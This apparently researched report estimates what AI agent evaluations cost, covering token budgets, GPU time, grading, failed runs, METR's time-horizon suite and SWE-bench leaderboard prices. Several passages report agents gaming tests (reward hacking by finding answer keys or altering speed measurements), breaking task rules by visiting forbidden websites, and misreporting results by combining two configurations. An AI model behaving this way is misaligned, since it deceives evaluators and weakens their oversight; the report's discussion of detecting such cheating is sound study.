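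Failing to solve a problem on a $300 budget is weak evidence that current methods can't solve it. An agent may find the right argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof of another Erdős conjecture that became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mostly because it relied on a result that nobody had formalised. Many of the 68 conjectures have also been solved since August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. We don't know whether Astra would have solved these with a larger budget, but the conjectures clearly weren't all beyond current methods.

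### One long session or several short ones

An evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget. With 100 million tokens, they can run a single session, or run five separate sessions of 20 million each and keep the best result.

Suppose a budget covers either one long session with a 50% chance of success or five short sessions with a 15% chance each. If the short sessions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, so splitting the budget is better. If each short session has only a 12% chance, the chance of at least one success falls to about 47%, and the long session is better. In general, *k* independent sessions that each succeed with probability *p* have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of at least one success.

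Zhang and colleagues cite *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), by Kaiyuan Liu, Qiuyang Mang and others, which compares continuing a session with starting independent ones. The study ran four agents on four benchmarks of open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. It compared the best solutions found at each budget and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Agents at first improved faster by continuing, but as sessions grew longer, they gained less by continuing than by starting again. Beyond that point, several shorter sessions can do better on the same total budget.

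Part of the advantage may come from the way histories grow. In the earlier example without compaction, a 400-step session used 81.8 million input tokens, while a 100-step session would use 5.45 million. One long session therefore uses as many input tokens as 15 short ones, which total 1,500 steps. The advantage is smaller in dollars with caching, where the $46 spent on the long session would pay for 11 short ones.

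McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison by dividing each benchmark's token limit among ten shorter runs and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. Averaged over six models, the score rose on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
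| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the budget into shorter runs helped most on the two benchmarks that only require answers to questions. On the three where agents use tools, it helped only when the total budget was large, above about 5–10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 23–30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below that, each run was too short to get far. Newer models gained less, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long one, though with only 12 problems, these differences could easily be chance. All these scores assume that someone can identify the successful run.

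Long sessions can waste a lot of money when nothing stops them. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which CORAL, a system of several agents that each keep one long session, tried to speed up a GPU program. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to 1 billion. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools at all. At about $1 per million tokens, the tokens used after the last improvement would have cost about $770.

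Zhang and colleagues' system, SLA, starts a new session for every attempt and passes on only the best code so far, a summary of results and an assignment. On another program-optimisation task, it needed 68 million tokens to match what the best competing system reached after 986 million. At GPT-5.5's prices, that is roughly $77 instead of $970. The comparison doesn't show that the shorter sessions caused the improvement, because the systems also differ in how they choose experiments. Zhang and colleagues did not test SLA with sessions that continue across attempts.

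Stopping a run when it falls behind or stops improving can reduce wasted spending, but it can also end good runs too early. On four large programming tasks, SLA trailed the best competing system after 175 million tokens and led after 700 million, although each system had only one run per task. Stopping at 175 million would have saved roughly $510 to $660 per run but reversed the ranking on all four tasks.

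## GPU time, sandboxes, grading and lost runs

A token limit caps only part of the bill. The evaluator also pays for the machine, the experiments, the grading, runs that fail for technical reasons, and people to read through runs that look suspicious.

All of these costs grow with the number of runs. The machine and the experiments also cost more the longer each run lasts. So do technical failures and human review, because a long run wastes more money when it fails and takes longer to read. Grading a run costs about the same whether the agent worked for one hour or twelve.

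### Machines and experiments

Cloud companies charge very different hourly prices for the same GPU. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of a question-answering system for scientists, lists prices from September 2026 for the H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. Specialist providers charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour, and the large cloud companies about $7 to $11. Amazon rents out H100s only in machines with eight, at $55.04 an hour, so an evaluator without enough runs to use all eight pays for idle GPUs.

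The cost also depends on whether the evaluator pays for the hours the agent uses or the hours the machine is reserved. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose machine-learning experiments, allows each run 40 hours on one H100 within 120 hours of wall-clock time. At specialist prices, 40 hours cost $80 to $140, while reserving the GPU for all 120 hours costs $240 to $420.

Experiments can use paid services as well as GPUs. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an OpenAI account with $1,000 of credit, since replicating some of the papers might require fine-tuning an OpenAI model. A run that used all the credit would cost more in experiments than in the agent's own tokens, which cost about $400 per run with o1.

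### MLE-bench as a worked example

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, entered agents in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Agents had up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with an A10, a much less powerful GPU than the H100. One pass therefore takes up to

75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours

The best agent combined o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a scaffold called AIDE. It used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass. Hugging Face puts the cost of a pass at roughly $5,500, assuming $1.50 per A10-hour. The list prices of o1-preview at the time give the same total:

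| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 1,800 hours | $1.50 per hour | $2,700 |
| Input tokens | 127.5 million | $15 per million | $1,913 |
| Output tokens | 15 million | $60 per million | $900 |
| Total | | | $5,513 |

That is about $74 per run, split almost evenly between tokens and hardware. The agent won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions, so each medal cost about $435. Chan and colleagues ran this agent through the full set of competitions 16 times, which would cost about $88,000 at the same rates.

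The hardware figure could be too low or too high. Each machine also had 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage, and $1.50 an hour may not cover all of that. At $3 an hour, the pass would cost about $8,200. But 1,800 hours is a maximum. AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours are up or it has produced 500 candidate solutions, but agents in the other two scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes. An evaluator who shuts the machine down at that point pays very little for that run's hardware.

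Longer runs raised the hardware cost much more than the score. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, it won medals in 11.8% of competitions, up from 8.7%. That is about two more medals per pass through the benchmark, and the GPU time for each pass would cost $11,250 instead of $2,700.

GPT-4o may not have needed a GPU. It won medals in 9.1% of competitions without one, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Evaluators could probably have saved much of the hardware cost for that model. Current agents may well make better use of a GPU, so it is worth testing a few tasks with and without one before paying for a full run.

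### What grading costs

Grading is almost free in MLE-bench because ordinary code compares the agent's predictions with the correct answers. In PaperBench, the agent submits a whole code repository, which is not simple to score.

The first step is to run the submission on a fresh machine to check whether the code produces the claimed results. Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for this, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, or about 14 cents of A10 time at $1.50 an hour. Scripts that replicate the full experiments would probably take much longer.

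A judge model then checks the submission against a list of criteria written with the help of one of the paper's authors. The 20 papers have 8,316 criteria in total, or about 416 each. The judge grades each criterion separately, and each time it receives the text of the paper and the most relevant files. This takes about 50 million input tokens per submission, or about 120,000 per criterion.

The researchers compared several judges with human graders. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and was 0.49 for random guessing:

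| Grader | Agreement (F1) | Cost per paper | Cost for 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $160 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $1,320 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $16,600 |
| Human expert | (the standard) | $1,200 | $24,000 |

The agent's own tokens cost about $8,000 for the 20 papers. Grading with o1 would therefore cost twice as much as the work it grades, and it would agree with the human graders hardly any better than o3-mini, which is why Starace and colleagues used o3-mini. With 240 GPU-hours at $1.50, a full pass costs about $9,700 with o3-mini as the judge and $25,000 with o1. (Hugging Face gives about $9,500 for the cheaper version.)

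The figure for human grading is probably too low. It is based on 12 hours of work at $100 an hour, but the researchers also report that grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours. At 30 hours, an expert would cost $3,000 per paper.

Grading costs rise if the evaluator grades a run several times to track progress. Starace and colleagues let o1 work on some papers for 36 hours and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. At $66 per grading, that comes to $330 per run.

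A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. This removes the need for GPUs, cuts grading to about $10 per paper and may halve the token cost of the runs to about $4,000 per pass. But its scores correlate only weakly with those on the full benchmark (r = 0.48 for o1). Even so, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a subset of Code-Dev and stops agents after one hour, partly to control costs.

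### Runs that produce no result

Some runs fail because a machine crashes, a provider refuses requests or someone has set up the task wrongly. If the evaluator repeats these runs until they work, the average cost of a valid run is

C + L × f / (1 − f)

where *C* is the cost of a run that works, *f* is the share of runs lost and *L* is the average amount spent on a run before it fails. Suppose an evaluator loses 10% of MLE-bench runs, on average halfway through. This adds about $4 to each valid run, or $306 to a pass. If the failures come at the very end, they add twice as much.

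Published failure rates are hard to compare. The results tables in PaperBench mark one of the study's 646 runs as lost to infrastructure problems. Hugging Face reports that environmental errors occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If all of those runs failed at the end and had to be repeated, and the repeats failed at the same rate, the bill would rise by two-thirds. The real increase is probably much smaller, because an agent can often work around an error and finish the task.

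Jobs that fail early cost little. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed image-recognition models for ten weeks. It submitted about 150 training jobs, of which about 130 ran for at least five minutes. The other 20 or so used almost no computing time. The longest job took about six days, and losing it at the end would have wasted as much time as losing more than 50 jobs of median length.

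Failures that nobody notices can be worse. During one run in *ResearchGym*, a training job crashed and its log stopped changing. The agent noticed this but decided that the output was probably delayed, and it was still waiting more than nine hours later. At $1.50 an hour, nine idle hours cost about $14, which is more than the $10 of tokens the benchmark allows for a standard run.

Problems with a provider can force researchers to abandon a model's evaluation. Starace and colleagues had to drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic's rate limits prevented them from finishing the runs, and Chan and colleagues gave up on Gemini 1.5 Pro after Google's filters repeatedly blocked its output. Retries can also lengthen the runs that do finish. PaperBench didn't count the time spent retrying requests towards the agent's limit, so a "12-hour" run could occupy its machine for longer.

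Published costs also tend to leave out the runs that researchers make while working out the set-up. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) is an exception. In one part of the project, agents searched for models that predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The final searches cost about $3,000 in tokens, a third of the total, and the exploratory runs before them cost about $6,000. Both figures are estimates at list prices and exclude computing time.

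### Checking suspicious runs

Agents sometimes break the rules, so evaluators have to check for cheating before they trust a score. They often use software to flag suspicious runs and have people read only those. The software is usually cheap, but paying people to read the flagged runs can be expensive.

PaperBench used a simple program to search the logs for websites the agents weren't allowed to use. After people checked the matches, the researchers disqualified 10 of the 646 runs. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for rule-breaking in the logs and compared the agents' code with the top public solutions. They read the flagged logs themselves and found no violations.

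The cost of human review depends on how many runs the software flags and how long each takes to read. If it flags 5% of runs and a reviewer needs two hours for each at $100 an hour, review adds $10 to the average run. That is 14% of the cost of a $74 MLE-bench run, but less than 3% of the cost of a $397 GPT-6 Astra run on the terminal benchmark. METR also has people review flagged runs.

*MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials science research, uses a cheap model to check every step of a run and an expensive model to check only the steps that the cheap one flags. Such checks cost more as runs get longer.

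Evaluators may also have to pay for another run if a review finds that a result is invalid and they still need a score. In *ResearchGym*, Claude Code reported two good results for one method of matching images with text, but they came from two different configurations. Each configuration worked in one direction (image to text or text to image) and failed almost completely in the other. The researchers threw out the result and marked the task as incomplete.

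### When hardware costs more than tokens

Comparing a run's hourly token spending with the hourly price of its hardware shows which will cost more. In MLE-bench, o1-preview used about $1.56 of tokens per hour on a GPU that cost $1.50 an hour. In PaperBench, o1 used about $33 of tokens per hour on the same type of GPU, so hardware was a small part of the bill.

*ResearchGym* limits a standard run to $10 of tokens and 12 hours, or at most 83 cents of tokens per hour if the run lasts that long. Most GPUs cost more than that per hour to rent. This is consistent with the estimate of roughly $660 for the whole benchmark, slightly more than half of it for time on an A100, an older and less powerful GPU than the H100. Hugging Face estimates $540 to $1,260 for the whole benchmark, but assumes that each run takes 24 hours.

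Hardware makes up far more of the bill in the ten-week project. Safdar and Saadeldin report about 2,400 GPU-hours on a mix of older and newer GPUs, which would cost $3,600 to $8,400 at $1.50 to $3.50 an hour. They didn't log token use but estimate it in the tens of millions, and 50 million tokens at $5 per million would cost $250. About 90% of the time was spent running training jobs or waiting for a GPU. The agent used no tokens during this time because it was instructed to stop after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking on it.

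Human labor may have been the largest cost. Supervising the agent took one to two hours a day. If it took that long on all 70 days, the total was 70 to 140 hours, or $7,000 to $14,000 at $100 an hour.

*MatHarness* shows a similar split between tokens and hardware, with about 970 GPU-hours of physics simulations and a much smaller bill for language models. The comparison is rough because the project kept no complete record of its token use. Hardware can also cost more than tokens when the model is expensive, if the experiments are large enough. In METR's runs on speeding up the training of a small language model, experiments account for 70–90% of the cost.

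Most coding and terminal tasks don't involve experiments on this scale, so tokens are usually the largest expense when the model is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's $397 runs on the terminal benchmark had a three-hour limit, so they used at least $132 of tokens an hour. Even Amazon's machine with eight H100s would cost less than half as much an hour. An average run with Tencent's hy4 on the same tasks cost $3.71, or about $1.24 an hour if it lasted the full three hours. At that rate, even a single A10 would cost more than the model.

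## What METR's evaluations cost to run

METR's time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs per model. METR's description of the procedure gives this number but no dollar total, so the cost has to be estimated from the task suite and the prices of similar runs. The tokens for one model probably cost between $10,000 and $100,000 at list prices. Staff time is extra, and could cost more than the tokens if the model is cheap.

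### From a new model to a time horizon

METR first gets access to the model and learns how it behaves. If the model isn't public yet, this includes setting up access controls and working out how a new API works. For open models, METR has to find a provider that serves the model correctly and, because many of the test tasks are private, keeps no data. It therefore can't simply choose the cheapest provider.

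Next, METR tunes the set-up on a small development set of tasks. It chooses a scaffold and fixes problems that make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The scaffold may be a simple loop such as ReAct or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. These tuning runs cost money but don't count towards the result. METR doesn't say how many it needs. Trying four scaffolds three times each on ten tasks would take 120 runs, about an eighth as many as the main evaluation.

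METR then launches six runs for each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. In theory, all the runs could finish in about a day, which would require about 42 simultaneous runs if the average run lasted an hour. In practice, METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. A mistake in one task can spoil all six of its runs. Repeating them would cost about $276 at $46 per run, as in the earlier 400-step example, or about $2,400 at $397 per run, as with GPT-6 Astra on the terminal benchmark.

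After the runs finish, METR checks whether the agent cheated and whether its token budget was large enough. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the scores, and METR fits the curve that gives the time horizon. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

In March 2026, METR changed its published estimates after correcting an error in how it fitted its curves, the last step of the evaluation. A correction like this only requires recalculating from existing results, while fixing a mistake in a task or a token limit can mean paying for the runs again.

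### What the November 2026 update changed

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's latest results. It covers public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

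Both additions probably make an evaluation more expensive. Agents can spend more on longer tasks, especially ones they fail. If METR added 20 tasks and ran each six times, the extra runs would cost about $48,000 per model at $397 per run, or $120,000 at $1,000 per run.

Open-ended tasks can also be expensive to score. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs. If a researcher spends two hours on each design and an hour costs $100, scoring 50 designs would cost $10,000.

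METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. When there are no successes, cost per success is undefined, and an evaluator can report only how much it spent.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Marking this kind of task is probably cheap once an evaluator has good human scores to compare with, but someone has to pay for those scores first.

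Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate, because METR needs to know how long people take to complete them. Paying someone $100 an hour for one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $4,000, and METR prefers to average several successful attempts. It can't always get them, so for some tasks in the earlier suite it relied on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. METR can spread the calibration cost over every model it tests on the task, but each new model needs its own runs.

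### Estimating the token bill

The simplest estimate multiplies 1,000 runs by a low and a high price per run. At $2, slightly more than the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the tokens would cost $2,000. At GPT-6 Astra's $397, they would cost $397,000. This range is too wide to be very useful. Neither end is likely, because METR's suite mixes short tasks with very long ones.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Six runs of each task would total 1,368, noticeably more than the "~1,000" in METR's description. The older suite would total 1,020, which is closer, so METR may have rounded 1,368 down or may not run every task for every model.

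The table below uses prices from other benchmarks. The cheap case assumes $2 for a run on a shorter task and $46 for a run on a long one. The expensive case uses GPT-6 Astra's averages of $18 on AgentTime, where many tasks are short, and $397 on the terminal benchmark.

| Human time for the task | Runs | Cheap case | Expensive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 1,182 | $2,364 | $21,276 |
| 8 hours or longer | 186 | $8,556 | $73,842 |
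| All tasks | 1,368 | $10,920 | $95,118 |

With the same mix of tasks, 1,000 runs would cost about $8,000 to $70,000.

In both cases, the long tasks account for 14% of the runs and almost 80% of the cost, so even a modest increase in the number of tasks can be expensive. At these prices, the older suite would have cost about $5,700 in the cheap case and $50,000 in the expensive one. The January expansion increased the number of tasks by 34% but would have raised these costs by about 90%.

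METR reports that the larger suite gives significantly tighter confidence intervals for recent models, especially at the upper end. Tasks of a few minutes are cheap to run, but they are of little use for measuring the limits of a model that solves nearly all of them.

The largest uncertainty in the estimate is how much METR's agents spend on long tasks. If METR allowed $1,000 for each of the 186 long runs and the agents used it all, those runs alone would cost $186,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. That limit would be a poor guide to spending on the time-horizon suite, since most of the money in those runs went to experiments rather than tokens.

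Hardware adds less, though some of METR's tasks involve machine learning and may need a GPU. If a tenth of the 1,368 runs each used an H100 for eight hours at $3 an hour, the rental would cost about $3,300. That would raise the total by 30% in the cheap case but hardly change it in the expensive one.

METR also publishes raw data from its evaluations, which other people have used to build tools. *Autonomy frontier tracker*, an independent dashboard, has one chart of the tokens needed for a "successful autonomous hour" and another that compares models by cost. But its sample records include human time and score, not tokens or dollars, so readers can't use them to check the cost of an individual run.

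The hours in a measure such as tokens per successful hour are probably hours of human work. Suppose an agent uses 20 million tokens on each attempt at a task that takes a person four hours, and succeeds half the time. It uses an average of 40 million tokens per success, or 10 million per hour of human work.

### Why METR pays for more than the score needs

METR tries to give an agent more tokens than it can use well, so that its score stops rising before it reaches the token limit. If many runs hit the limit while the score is still rising, METR has to raise the limit and run those tasks again, or accept an estimate that is probably too low.

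Underestimating a model's ability is a particular problem for METR because it uses its evaluations to judge risks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR considers whether AI could automate AI research or replicate itself outside human control. It tries to put an upper limit on the risk from further development over the next six months. If a small token budget hid part of the model's ability, that limit would be too low. An unnecessarily large budget wastes money but doesn't create this danger.

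The total therefore overstates the cost of reaching a given score. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, raising the limit from $50 to $100 per run increased the total cost from $3,000 to $5,450, but the agent solved only two more tasks. Quoting $5,450 as the cost of solving about 50 tasks would make the agent look 82% more expensive than it is with the $50 limit.

The error grows when someone compares a strong model with a weaker one. Suppose an older model never solves more than 40 of those tasks, however much is spent on it. The newer agent can match it with a limit of $10 per run, for a total of $800. Anyone who compares only the two models' total costs will miss this and may conclude that progress has become more expensive, even if the old level of performance has become cheaper.

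METR runs each task six times, which gives a better estimate of how reliably an agent succeeds. Running each task once would cost a sixth as much, or about $1,800 and $16,000 in the two cases above. That may be enough for a rough idea of a model's ability, although the result would depend more on luck.

However, the estimate leaves out the runs on the development set and any runs that METR had to restart. If these added 20%, the cost in the expensive case would rise from $95,000 to $114,000.

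### What cheating does to the bill

An agent cheats when it gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key or changing the program that measures its speed. METR calls this *reward hacking*. Cheating can ruin an expensive evaluation. In METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours under one way of scoring the cheating runs and over 270 hours under another.

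Scoring a cheating run as a failure lowers the fitted curve and shortens the time horizon, and scoring it as a success does the opposite. The choice changes how much the evaluator learns from the runs, but not the runs themselves or their cost.

The estimate could move this far partly because it depends on a small part of the suite. Nearly every recent model can solve the short tasks, so the results on the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, so cheating on a few of them can change the estimate a great deal. These tasks are also the most expensive to run.

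More runs on the same tasks might not help, because an agent that cheats by exploiting a loophole in a task may well do so again. METR would have to close the loophole and repeat all six runs. Even then, the suite couldn't confirm a horizon of 270 hours, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

Cheating also distorts cost per success. Suppose six runs on one task turn out as follows:

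- three runs cheat, at $10 each
- one run solves the task honestly, for $40
- two runs fail after spending $100 each

The total cost is $270, which comes to $67.50 per success if the cheating runs count as successes, or $270 for the only success if they count as failures. Cheating runs may often be short because a shortcut saves work. If so, counting them as successes makes the agent look both more capable and cheaper.

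Most of the cost of finding the cheating is labor. The transcript of a 400-step run contains about 404,000 tokens, so having a model read it once costs about $2 at $5 per million input tokens. Reading 1,368 transcripts of that length would cost about $2,800, and most of METR's runs are probably much shorter.

Human review is far more expensive. It would cost about $13,700 at the earlier estimate of $10 per run, which assumed that software flags 5% of runs. That is more than all the tokens cost in the cheap case. If software flagged 20% of runs, human review would cost about $55,000.

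### Free credits and two large sums

METR can pay much less than list price for an evaluation because model developers sometimes give it free credits. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen an API key in March and used "a substantial amount of credits". ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* puts the amount at $600,000 over three weeks and says the developer had given METR the credits for free.

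We can infer a little about METR's normal spending from the theft. The attackers used about $200,000 a week, roughly twice the high estimate of the token bill for one evaluation, and nobody noticed. METR explained that it was "accustomed to running evaluations and experiments that use large volumes of tokens". Between February and early May 2026, it published time horizons for eight models. At the rates in the table, those evaluations would have cost about $87,000 to $760,000. The upper figure is almost certainly too high for that period, because it uses the prices of GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

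But gaps in METR's monitoring may better explain why it didn't notice the theft sooner. According to ITPro, METR had no way to put a spending limit on a key at the time, and its usage dashboard didn't show everyone when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit. Staff were also used to odd rate limits and errors from testing unreleased models. An organisation that paid for its tokens would probably have noticed the theft by the time the invoice arrived.

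Free credits may also affect how METR designs its evaluations. If extra tokens cost it nothing, METR has little reason to stop a run early or limit spending on failed runs. A university group that used the same token limits would have to pay for the tokens.

In October 2026, METR described an incident investigation that reportedly used about $400,000 in API credits over six days. Neither this sum nor the stolen $600,000 is the cost of a benchmark run, so dividing either by 1,000 runs would give a meaningless cost per run.

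With free tokens, METR's main constraint is probably the time of the people who set up the models, repair the tasks and read the suspicious runs. In early September 2026, its list of time horizons still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it skips some models because its capacity is limited, and that it is working to make the process faster. If two people worked full-time on an evaluation for two weeks, their 160 hours would cost $16,000 at $100 an hour. That is more than the tokens cost in the cheap case and about a sixth of what they cost in the expensive one.

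## What coding benchmarks and cost-tracking leaderboards report

Several coding benchmarks and leaderboards publish dollar totals for their evaluations, though METR doesn't. Most of their prices are for short tasks. On the best-known coding benchmark, an average run now costs between $0.01 and $4, depending on the model. Prices for runs of several hours are harder to find and range from about $4 to $400.

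The sources also count different things, so one leaderboard can list a model at 12 times the price another lists for much the same tasks.

### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that people have checked.

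A person would need less than an hour for 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, run by the model-testing company Vals AI, lists 194 tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, 261 that take 15 minutes to an hour, 42 that take one to four hours, and three that take more than four hours. Most agents finish a task in a few minutes.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) stopped each run at $4 because their budget was limited, and submitted whatever edits the agent had made by then. They reported average costs of $1.59 with GPT-4 Turbo and $2.59 with Claude 3 Opus. These early averages can be misleading because they cover only the tasks the agent solved, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 out of 2,294.

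If the failed runs cost as much as the successful ones, each solved task cost about $13, including failures. If every failure reached the $4 limit, it cost about $30. The actual figure may be closer to $30, because failures tend to be expensive. *SWE-Effi* (2025) tested the same scaffold with GPT-4o-mini and found that failed attempts used over four times as many resources as successful ones.

A SWE-bench post about GPT-5 (2025) also reports that agents "succeed fast, but fail slowly". Most models that solved a task did so in fewer than 50 steps. The SWE-bench leaderboard stops a run at $3 or 250 steps, so running all 500 tasks costs at most slightly more than $1,500. With the small model GPT-5-mini, it cost $18, or less than four cents per task.

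### The price of a pass in 2026

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, a paper about stopping runs early, collected prices for three newer models in June 2026. The figures come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that tests every model with the same scaffold, called OpenHands. The cost per run, in brackets, is the cost of the pass divided by the number of tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | "Claude 5" | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
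|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | $715 ($1.43) | $760 ($1.52) | $935 ($1.87) |
| SWT-bench (software testing) | 500 | $735 ($1.47) | $460 ($0.92) | $810 ($1.62) |
| Commit0 (building software from scratch) | 54 | $674 ($12.48) | $300 ($5.56) | $64 ($1.19) |
| GAIA (finding information) | 165 | $1,305 ($7.91) | $122 ($0.74) | $297 ($1.80) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs involving images) | 517 | $2,270 ($4.39) | $1,453 ($2.81) | $641 ($1.24) |

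"Claude 5" is the paper's label and doesn't identify an exact model, so nobody can check that column against Anthropic's price list.

SWE-bench Multimodal has the most expensive pass, at $2,270, but Commit0 is more informative about long runs. Its individual runs were the most expensive of the five benchmarks for both Claude and GPT-5.5, though a full pass costs less because it has only 54 tasks.

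Gemini's runs on Commit0 cost only $1.19, possibly because they ended early. *The OpenHands Index* (Michelini and Neubig) reports that Claude and GPT models did best at this kind of long development work. Without Gemini's score, we can't tell whether its runs cost so little because they were efficient or because they failed.

The table also shows that the models' relative costs change greatly from one benchmark to another. "Claude 5" and GPT-5.5 cost about the same on SWE-bench Verified, but "Claude 5" cost almost 11 times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA. Gemini was the most expensive of the three on the first two benchmarks and the cheapest on Commit0 and SWE-bench Multimodal.

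Vals AI's leaderboard covers many more models on SWE-bench Verified. It uses mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold that gives the model a command line and nothing else. These are some of its results up to September 2026, with the cost of a pass calculated from the cost per run:

| Model | Score | Cost per run | Tokens per run | Time per run | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 1.09M | 9m 37s | $645 |
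| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | 0.76M | 4m 00s | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | 0.51M | 3m 02s | $575 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | 0.78M | 3m 21s | $20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 88.8% | $0.01 | 1.07M | 3m 22s | $5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | $1.36 | 0.98M | 7m 06s | $680 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66.4% | $4.00 | 2.59M | 19m 04s | $2,000 |

Mistral Medium 3.5 cost about 400 times as much per run as DeepSeek V4 Flash and solved far fewer tasks. It used about two and a half times as many tokens, so nearly all of the difference in cost comes from its higher price per token.

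At the top of the table, spending more improves results very little. Claude Opus 5 solved three more of the 500 tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and its pass cost $595 more.

Run time predicts cost no better here than on the longer tasks discussed earlier. The slowest entry on the leaderboard, GLM 5.3 Flash, took 64 minutes per run and cost two cents.

Vals AI's prices appear to include the discount for cached input. GPT-5.5 used about 978,000 tokens per run, which would cost at least $4.89 at its full input price of $5 per million tokens, but the listed cost is $1.36.

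### The scaffold changes the price

Vals AI also tested a few models in more than one scaffold. GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 per run in mini-SWE-agent, $1.13 in Factory and $0.65 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent and $0.67 in Claude Code.

In both cases the cheaper scaffolds scored lower. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 14 more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, but each pass cost $625 more, or about $45 per additional task. A company choosing a coding tool might prefer the cheaper set-up, while an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should probably pay the extra.

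Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $1.87 per run in OpenHands, compared with $0.78 in mini-SWE-agent, on the same 500 tasks. Different settings or changes in token prices could explain some of that gap.

### A test with known faults

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding faulty tests that reject correct fixes and evidence that models had been trained on some of the problems. Vals AI has also stopped running the benchmark on new models because the best ones now solve nearly all the problems.

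These faults also affect the prices. A model that has memorized a repair from its training data can go straight to the right file, so its run may be shorter and cheaper than a run on an equally hard repair to unfamiliar code. Faulty tests raise the cost per success by marking some correct repairs as failures.

This makes one trend hard to interpret. In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 led Vals AI's table, solving 65.0% of tasks at $1.24 per run. By September 2026, the leading model solved 97.0% at nearly the same price, $1.29, and several others scored over 65% for one or two cents, roughly a hundredth of what Claude Sonnet 4 had cost.

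Some of that drop is surely real, since token prices have fallen and models have improved. But Vals AI's set-up also seems to have changed, because the 2025 agents had a search tool and the current ones have only a command line. Models may also have learned more of the answers. The price of the same score on new tasks has probably fallen less.

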